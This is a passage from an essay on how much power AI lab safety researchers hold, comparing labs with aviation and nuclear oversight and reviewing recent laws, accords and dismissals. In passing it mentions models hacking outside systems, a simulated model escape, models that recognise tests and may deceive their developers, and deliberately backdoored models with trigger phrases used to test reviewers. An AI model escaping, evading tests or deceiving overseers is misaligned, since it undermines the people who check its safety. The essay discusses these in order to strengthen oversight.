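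These statements are good evidence of what the writers thought, but they come from a small and unusual group, so they could make dissatisfaction look more or less common than it is. People who are content with their influence seldom publish a letter about it, and people who leave unhappy may also stay silent. Until 2024, OpenAI asked departing staff to sign agreements not to criticise the company, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. It dropped the practice after the agreements became public.

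Departures can also be a sign of high standing. Leike joined Anthropic within weeks of leaving to lead similar work. A safety researcher with offers from rival labs has bargaining power that the criticality engineers at Los Alamos lacked.

The Financial Times reported in August 2026 that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team at the end of July, weeks after the attack on Hugging Face and about seven months after advertising for someone to lead the team. But OpenAI told Constantin, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team". The two accounts agree on much of the new arrangement, in which senior staff are responsible for different risks, such as biology and cyber.

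This change could bring the specialists closer to the people training the models. But if different people assess cyberattacks and self-improvement, each may miss a danger that involves both, and nobody may be responsible for combining their findings. Jain, as head of safety, could combine them if she has the time and authority.

### The three dismissals at OpenAI

On 9 October 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". The company said an investigation had found that they broke clear policies on handling sensitive information. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to an Associated Press report published by ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

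The researchers gave a different account. Korbak said OpenAI told him it had dismissed him over how he had communicated with METR, the outside evaluator it had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face attack. He said that talking to METR was his job and that he received no further details. Balesni had worked with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems easy to monitor. The researchers' letter said he had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. He believed OpenAI had dismissed all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

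Both sides could be partly right. A researcher might break a confidentiality rule while trying to make sure an outside evaluator understood a danger. A lab needs such rules, since a careless message could reveal how to defeat its safeguards. But OpenAI did not say publicly what the three had disclosed, so outsiders can't tell whether the breach was serious or whether the company would have treated a capabilities researcher the same way.

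The researchers' letter also warned of a "chilling" effect on the colleagues they left behind, as Dent (2026) reported in *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*. This could happen even if OpenAI was right about the breach. An employee who doesn't know exactly what the three did wrong may tell an evaluator less than the rules allow, just to be safe. Approvers at Boeing had similar reason to be careful after colleagues received poor ratings.

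OpenAI has since made some of these rules clearer. Five weeks later, it admitted METR and other organisations as embedded assessors, and the published protocols include a section on discussions with employees. 日本時事新聞 reports that under OpenAI's disclosure policy, any employee can propose that the company publish a safety incident, and the Safety Advisory Group settles disagreements. Data on how often staff use these routes, and what happens to their careers afterwards, would be better evidence than either side's statements about the dismissals.

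### Founders, leaders and scarce researchers

More people with a background in safety have reached the top of the leading AI companies than did so in any of the older industries. Amodei was working on AI risks at least five years before Anthropic was founded, and so were some of its other founders. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, has led the company's council on the safety of very advanced AI. A young researcher who joins a safety team at either company can see that safety work doesn't keep people from reaching senior posts.

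Founders, however, gained their rank by creating a company, and they now have to keep it competitive. A safety researcher who joins today may have a founder's sympathy but not a founder's power. We also don't know how often labs promote people from safety teams compared with capabilities teams.

Ordinary researchers also have some power because they are hard to replace. The Brookings essay describes how OpenAI's staff threatened to leave together after the board dismissed the chief executive in 2023, and got him back. It argues that employees could use the same power to influence how labs test models and which research gets resources. But it concedes that perhaps no single employee could stop a release, and that others will replace those who resign. The staff's threat in 2023 also overturned a decision by the board, which was supposed to oversee the company's leaders.

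Safety-minded staff also have influence through recruitment. Amodei says many recruits chose Anthropic because of a particular responsible practice. He says he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and that those companies nearly always become more interested in the practice. He has an interest in promoting this account, but a rival could check part of it by asking candidates why they declined an offer. Labs could also count how many researchers ask to move from capabilities to safety each year, and how many ask to move the other way.

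## Which methods from the older industries would work at AI labs?

Safety researchers at AI labs are well paid and sought after, but the chief executive usually makes the final decision on a release. The older industries tried to strengthen the position of engineers in similar situations through sign-off authority, personal licences, approvers who answer to a regulator, outside audits, and better pay and recruitment. Each method relied on conditions that AI labs only partly meet.

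### How AI labs differ from aircraft makers and reactors

The largest difference between AI labs and the older industries is that nobody has agreed on a standard for a safe model. An engineer who refuses to approve a weak wing can point to the load that the rules require it to carry. AI labs write their own danger thresholds and revise them often. A model that behaves well in a test may also behave differently once millions of people use it, so even a clear test result doesn't settle whether the model is safe.

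Safety staff at a lab are hard to count because some safety work also improves the product. A lab that wants to look careful can list a researcher who trains models to follow instructions as safety staff, even though that work also helps sell the product.

Labs release models much faster than Boeing releases aircraft. A three-month review adds 5% to a five-year aircraft programme, but at a lab it could take up all the time between two model releases.

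AI safety researchers are also scarce and can easily move to a rival, so managers have less power to threaten their careers than managers at Boeing had over engineers. But if a researcher leaves, the lab loses someone who understands the dangers of its models.

### What the new rules give safety staff

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI, which is now part of SpaceX, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is Trump's name for AI in general, as Hiscott and Hendrycks explain in *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (2026). The accord has four layers, according to Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026):

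1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and how it behaves, during training and in use.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor also assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company acts on them.

*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists the dates the companies agreed on in December. By 31 December 2026, each company should form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for the technical controls. Minimum standards for the controls are due by 31 January 2027. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The companies also "will aim" to hold a board committee meeting by the end of January, according to the White House wording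 quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

The accord could help safety staff by giving them a route to the board that bypasses the chief executive, much as New York's banking rule does for security chiefs. But it gives them no power to stop a release and no protection against dismissal, and a company that missed a deadline would not be breaking the law. Trump called the accord "morally binding", while Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told reporters it was only "a start", according to Basu's *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026).

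Three states have passed laws on catastrophic risks from AI. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act follows in January 2027. Illinois's SB 315 starts in 2027 and adds yearly audits from 2028. All three cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations and put the heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish and follow a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. None of the laws creates a post like a bank's CISO or gives an employee a veto.

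The RAISE Act began as a stronger bill. Its sponsor, Alex Bores, wanted to require labs to have a safety plan, let outsiders review it, disclose serious incidents and not fire employees who flagged risks. Lawmakers dropped the outside review and the employee protections, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). Bores's office said New York's labour law already covered most of the conduct in the employee section. The governor's changes later removed a ban on releasing a model that its developer judged unreasonably dangerous.

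The same changes took a small piece of formal authority away from safety staff. An earlier text from the New York State Senate required developers to "designate senior personnel" responsible for compliance. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* repealed and replaced that text. Large developers must still give the state three points of contact, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law*, but being a contact gives nobody influence over a release. The law's new office sits in the Department of Financial Services, which already requires banks to appoint a CISO. The office can add reporting and publication requirements, so it could perhaps make labs disclose who can delay a release.

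California protects safety staff more directly. A state law (AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025) defines a "covered employee" as someone responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A lab may not punish a covered employee for telling the authorities or a manager about a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe or a breach of the law. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal channel for reports and share those reports with directors every quarter.

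A covered employee who sues only has to show that the report probably contributed to the punishment. The lab then has to prove, by "clear and convincing evidence", that it would have done the same without the report. A similar rule could have helped the Boeing approvers who received poor ratings after winning an argument, because the manager would have had to justify the ratings.

SB 53's protection has gaps. The law defines a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of damage, so a vague worry about rushed testing might not qualify. Outside evaluators are also missing from the list of people who may receive a report. The law might not cover conversations with METR like those that Tomek Korbak links to his dismissal from OpenAI, unless the employee had also told someone on the list. *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* (Luskin,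 2025) welcomes the secure channel and the duty to tell employees their rights, but criticizes the protections overall.

Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) copies most of these protections, including the ban on retaliation, but leaves out an important remedy, the private right to sue. A researcher fired in retaliation would have to rely on other laws, such as the state's general Whistleblower Act.

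The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks and to report serious incidents. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to inspect these models, restrict their sale and fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with $10 billion in revenue could be fined up to $300 million, which is 300 times the largest fine for a first violation in Illinois. The Act extends the EU's whistleblower rules to people who report breaches, but it doesn't create a safety officer role. Companies that sign the voluntary code of practice promise to say who manages the most serious risks and to give those people enough staff, money and computing power.

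| Rule | Power for a safety employee | Protection for a safety employee |
|---|---|---|
| White House accord | Reports to a board committee | None |
| California SB 53 | None beyond the lab's own framework | Ban on retaliation, with a right to sue |
| New York RAISE Act | None beyond the lab's own framework | None of its own |
| Illinois SB 315 | None, but an auditor must assess it | Ban on retaliation, without a right to sue |
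| EU AI Act | Resources, if the lab signs the code | EU whistleblower rules |

### Sign-off authority

The power to refuse approval works best when approvers can base a refusal on a clear standard and their careers don't depend on the managers who wanted the approval. AI labs don't yet fully meet either condition.

*The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026) compares today's AI labs with NASA before Challenger, the nuclear industry before Three Mile Island, and Boeing. Normalisation of deviance is the sociologist Diane Vaughan's term for people gradually accepting a breach of safety norms because nothing has gone wrong yet. The paper recommends that a lab's safety organisation have authority to delay or halt a release, and that managers under pressure to ship be unable to override it. It also recommends that labs record safety objections, answer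 them in writing, and let staff take them to someone outside those managers' chain of command.

An unlimited veto would be hard to use without a pass mark. Suppose a biologist at a lab thinks a new model gives slightly too much help to someone making a toxin, but a colleague reads the same test results and disagrees. The biologist can't cite a rule, as an engineer could if a wing were too weak, and a rival may launch its own model within weeks. A chief executive who gave her an unlimited veto might soon look for someone less willing to use it.

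A narrower power would suit labs better. A safety officer could refuse to sign until the lab had finished every test its framework promises, since people can easily agree on whether a test is finished. For other worries, the officer could order a short hold, perhaps ten days. The chief executive could end the hold early, but only by sending the board written reasons.

Requiring executives to answer safety warnings in writing would make the warnings harder to lose. Basu cites a New York Times report that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. If the executives had been required to reply in writing, the board could have read both the warnings and the replies.

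A state law, SB 53, could already give such a hold some force, because a large developer that breaks its own framework faces a fine of up to $1 million. If the framework gave the safety officer a hold, ignoring the hold would be a violation, and a covered employee could report it without having to show that a catastrophe was likely. But the company writes the framework and can remove the hold later, provided it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days.

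### Personal licences

Licences protect reactor operators because a company can't legally run a reactor without licensed staff. The United States also tried licensing software engineers. The National Council of Examiners for Engineering and Surveying, which writes the exams for professional engineers, first offered a software exam in 2013, but only 81 people had taken it when the council announced that it would withdraw the exam after April 2019. Most developers could do the same work for the same employers without a licence, so they had little reason to study for one.

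Lawmakers could avoid that problem by making a licence compulsory for some jobs at AI labs. But they would need an exam, and an exam would need an agreed body of knowledge so that examiners could mark answers wrong. AI safety researchers still disagree about some basic questions in their field. In nuclear power, physicists agree on what happens to hot water in a reactor when the pressure falls, and an examiner can use a simulator to watch how a candidate deals with a stuck valve.

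Suppose, for example, that each question on an exam asks which of two safety proposals is better. A typical researcher who knows the examiners' answer to half the questions and guesses the rest would score 75% on average.

A licensing exam built from such questions would be unfair. If it had 40 questions and a pass mark of 80%, about seven in ten researchers like her would fail. A lower pass mark would let more of them pass, but also more lucky guessers.

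This example makes the field as a whole look worse than it is, because the ability to judge a research proposal is harder to test than many practical skills. Questions such as how to keep a model off the internet or protect its weights from theft have better answers. The closest counterpart to a reactor operator is the person on duty who watches a training run and can halt it. An examiner could simulate a model's escape and see whether the candidate notices and stops the run in time.

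A law could require someone with this narrow licence to be on every shift during the largest training runs, as the rules for reactors do. The licence would be much less useful for alignment researchers, who study problems that don't yet have agreed solutions. Examiners would also have to rewrite the test often so that it covered how to contain the newest models.

### Approvers who answer to a regulator

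Boeing's approvers show that when a regulator gives company employees the authority to approve work, it also needs enough experts to support an employee who refuses, and some control over who gets the job and who sets the pay.

None of the three state laws requires an agency to approve a model before release. The agencies collect reports and impose fines, so lab employees have no power to grant or withhold approval on the government's behalf. In September 2026 Trump said he was considering a ten-person board to police the safety of AI tools but didn't say who might sit on it, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026).

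A regulator would also struggle to find staff. Barkett and colleagues argue that people learn how to evaluate the most capable systems by building them, so the expertise collects inside the labs and outside bodies fall further behind every year. This is a good reason to use a lab's own employees as approvers, because they know the model best. But officials with less expertise might be unable to tell when an approver had given in to pressure.

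Approvers would be easier to oversee in AI than in aviation, because very few companies build the most capable models. The FAA office overseeing Boeing had one engineer for more than 60 approvers. If a government appointed five approvers at each of six labs, an agency with ten engineers could get to know all 30. The government should also choose the approvers, let them call the agency freely and give lab managers no say in their pay. Without these safeguards, labs would probably repeat Boeing's difficulties.

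The lack of a pass mark is a bigger obstacle, because an approver needs rules to apply. Until regulators write some, a more practical substitute is to have outside evaluators work inside the labs, as METR and others now do at OpenAI. They can't approve or block anything, but lab managers don't control their careers.

### Outside audits

Lawmakers have made more progress on audits than on the other methods. Most of the recent AI rules require developers to assess and disclose their risks, according to Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026), but Illinois also requires independent verification. It is the first state to require this, as Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) explain in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*.

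From 2028, each large developer must hire an outside auditor every year to check its compliance with the law's main safety section, including whether it has followed its own framework. The Illinois General Assembly set several rules to keep the auditor independent and informed:

- Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other.
- The fee may not depend on the result.
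- The auditor must have access to people with technical expertise in the safety of frontier models.
- The developer must provide all the material reasonably necessary, including unredacted documents.

The auditor's assessment of the developer's internal controls bears directly on the standing of safety staff, because it must cover the "designation and empowerment" of the senior people responsible for those controls. An auditor could write, for example, that the head of safety cannot delay a release and learned about the last one a week beforehand. The developer must publish the report within 30 days of receiving it. It can redact trade secrets and security details, but it would have trouble justifying the redaction of such a finding on either ground.

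The audits still lack an agreed standard. Illinois tells auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", but AI auditors have only begun to develop the kind of standards that financial auditors have developed over decades. The companies that signed the White House accord agreed to meet regularly to write standards for AI safety. Nuclear operators also set standards for one another, but they all stood to lose from an accident at any plant. AI labs compete more directly and might agree only on standards that the least careful lab can already meet.

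Yearly audits are also slow for this industry. If a lab releases a model every two months, each audit will cover six releases, most of which will have been in use for months by the time the report appears. An audit can still show whether the lab usually does what it promises, but it can't replace a review before each release.

Another weakness is that the lab chooses and pays its own auditor. An auditor who wants next year's contract may soften a finding even though the fee doesn't depend on the result. Barkett and colleagues want evaluators' funding to come from sources other than the companies they evaluate. Illinois already divides its administrative costs among large developers, so it could collect audit fees the same way and assign the auditors itself.

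### Pay and recruitment

Boeing offered its approvers incentive pay and still had trouble keeping them, so extra pay helps only if the job is otherwise worth having. AI labs don't need to raise salaries much to fill their safety teams, but they could change how they pay reviewers.

A release reviewer with $3 million in company shares loses $60,000 if she recommends a delay and the share price falls by 2%. A lab could avoid this loss by paying reviewers in cash or letting them exchange their shares for a fund that invests in many companies. This would be cheap and need no new law, but reviewers would still face pressure from colleagues whose shares fell.

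Selective recruitment made naval reactor engineers an elite, but they also controlled the technical requirements. If a lab hired brilliant safety researchers and then ignored them, many would take their experience to its rivals. A lab could link recruitment to influence by requiring a year in safety review before anyone can lead a large training run. Ambitious capabilities researchers would then want the posting, and the leaders of training runs would know what reviewers look for.

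*Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) draws lessons for AI from earlier disasters and recommends high-level posts for safety staff and incentives for "curmudgeons", meaning extremely critical thinkers. A performance review that counts launches will rarely favour such people. Managers could instead give credit for a well-argued objection even when later tests show that the model was fine, since a reviewer who is never wrong probably raises too few objections.

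The shortage of safety researchers gives labs' internal safety staff bargaining power but weakens the bodies that check the labs. Audit organisations and state offices recruit from the same small group, and few can match a lab's pay. An auditor who hopes to work at the lab next year also has a reason to be lenient. Illinois bans financial interests between a lab and its auditor and requires the audit report to disclose the conflicts of interest of the people involved, but the law doesn't stop them from taking a job at the lab afterwards.

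### Does the comparison hold?

Some researchers doubt that the older industries have much to teach AI labs. Unlike a valve or a wing, an advanced AI model may behave well because it detects that it is being tested. If a model can recognise tests, passing a hundred of them may be little better evidence of safety than passing one. California and Illinois both take this possibility seriously, since they count some cases of a model deceiving its developer as critical safety incidents.

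Kroll and colleagues argue that AI is not too novel for traditional safety methods. They say that safety depends on the whole system, including managers, incentives and users, and that an accident can happen even when every part meets its specification. In many disasters, people inside the organisation knew about the hazard and nobody acted. This could happen at an AI lab too, however unusual its technology is. But they set aside dangers from hypothetical future AI, so their argument will not satisfy people who worry mainly about models much more capable than today's.

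Barkett and colleagues acknowledge limits to their comparison. They chose three disasters because the records were good, so the cases can't show how often similar organisations avoid disaster. AI failures are also harder to measure than wear on a rubber seal, and AI labs are more aware of their risks than NASA or Boeing were at a comparable stage.

They also concede that the evidence from labs fits two explanations. Researchers leave and safety policies change both when an organisation is drifting towards an accident and when it is learning. They suggest looking at when a lab rewrites its rules. If the changes follow new findings about danger, the lab is probably learning, whereas a rewrite soon after a rival's launch suggests that competition is weakening the rules. Anyone with the published versions of the rules and a list of launch dates could begin this work.

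Reporting lines, protection for staff and separate pay should transfer to AI labs more easily than broad licences or government approvers. An employee who depends on a project manager for her next raise faces much the same problem whether she reviews wings or AI models. Licences and government approvers are harder to transfer because the older industries relied on settled technical knowledge when they used them.

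### Could a strong safety office cause delay or empty ritual?

A strong safety office could make a careful lab slower than its rivals. If a lab released six models a year and held each release candidate for a two-week review, the holds would total 12 weeks. The most careful lab might then fall behind, leaving a less careful one with the best models. Labs can reduce the delay by reviewing models during training and limiting how long holds last. They can't eliminate it, because a review that never delays anything isn't much of a check. A rule that applies to every lab spreads the burden more fairly, which is an argument for laws over voluntary accords.

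The greater danger may be that a lab adopts every method described here as a ritual and is no safer. Kroll and colleagues warn of "symbolic compliance" and say nobody has shown that current auditing and documentation of models reduce risk. Barkett and colleagues argue that a company can complete every safety process and still have a disaster, because people drift towards danger while following the rules. This is a problem for any plan that consists mostly of new documents, including much of what the state laws require.

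A lab can test whether its safety reviews catch faults. It could train models with hidden faults, such as a willingness to help with a banned task when a user includes a certain phrase, and give them to reviewers along with the models they normally review. If the reviewers missed most of the faults, the lab would know that their approval was weak evidence of safety. If they found most of them, safety staff would have evidence of their value without waiting for an accident, which they have lacked in nearly every industry.
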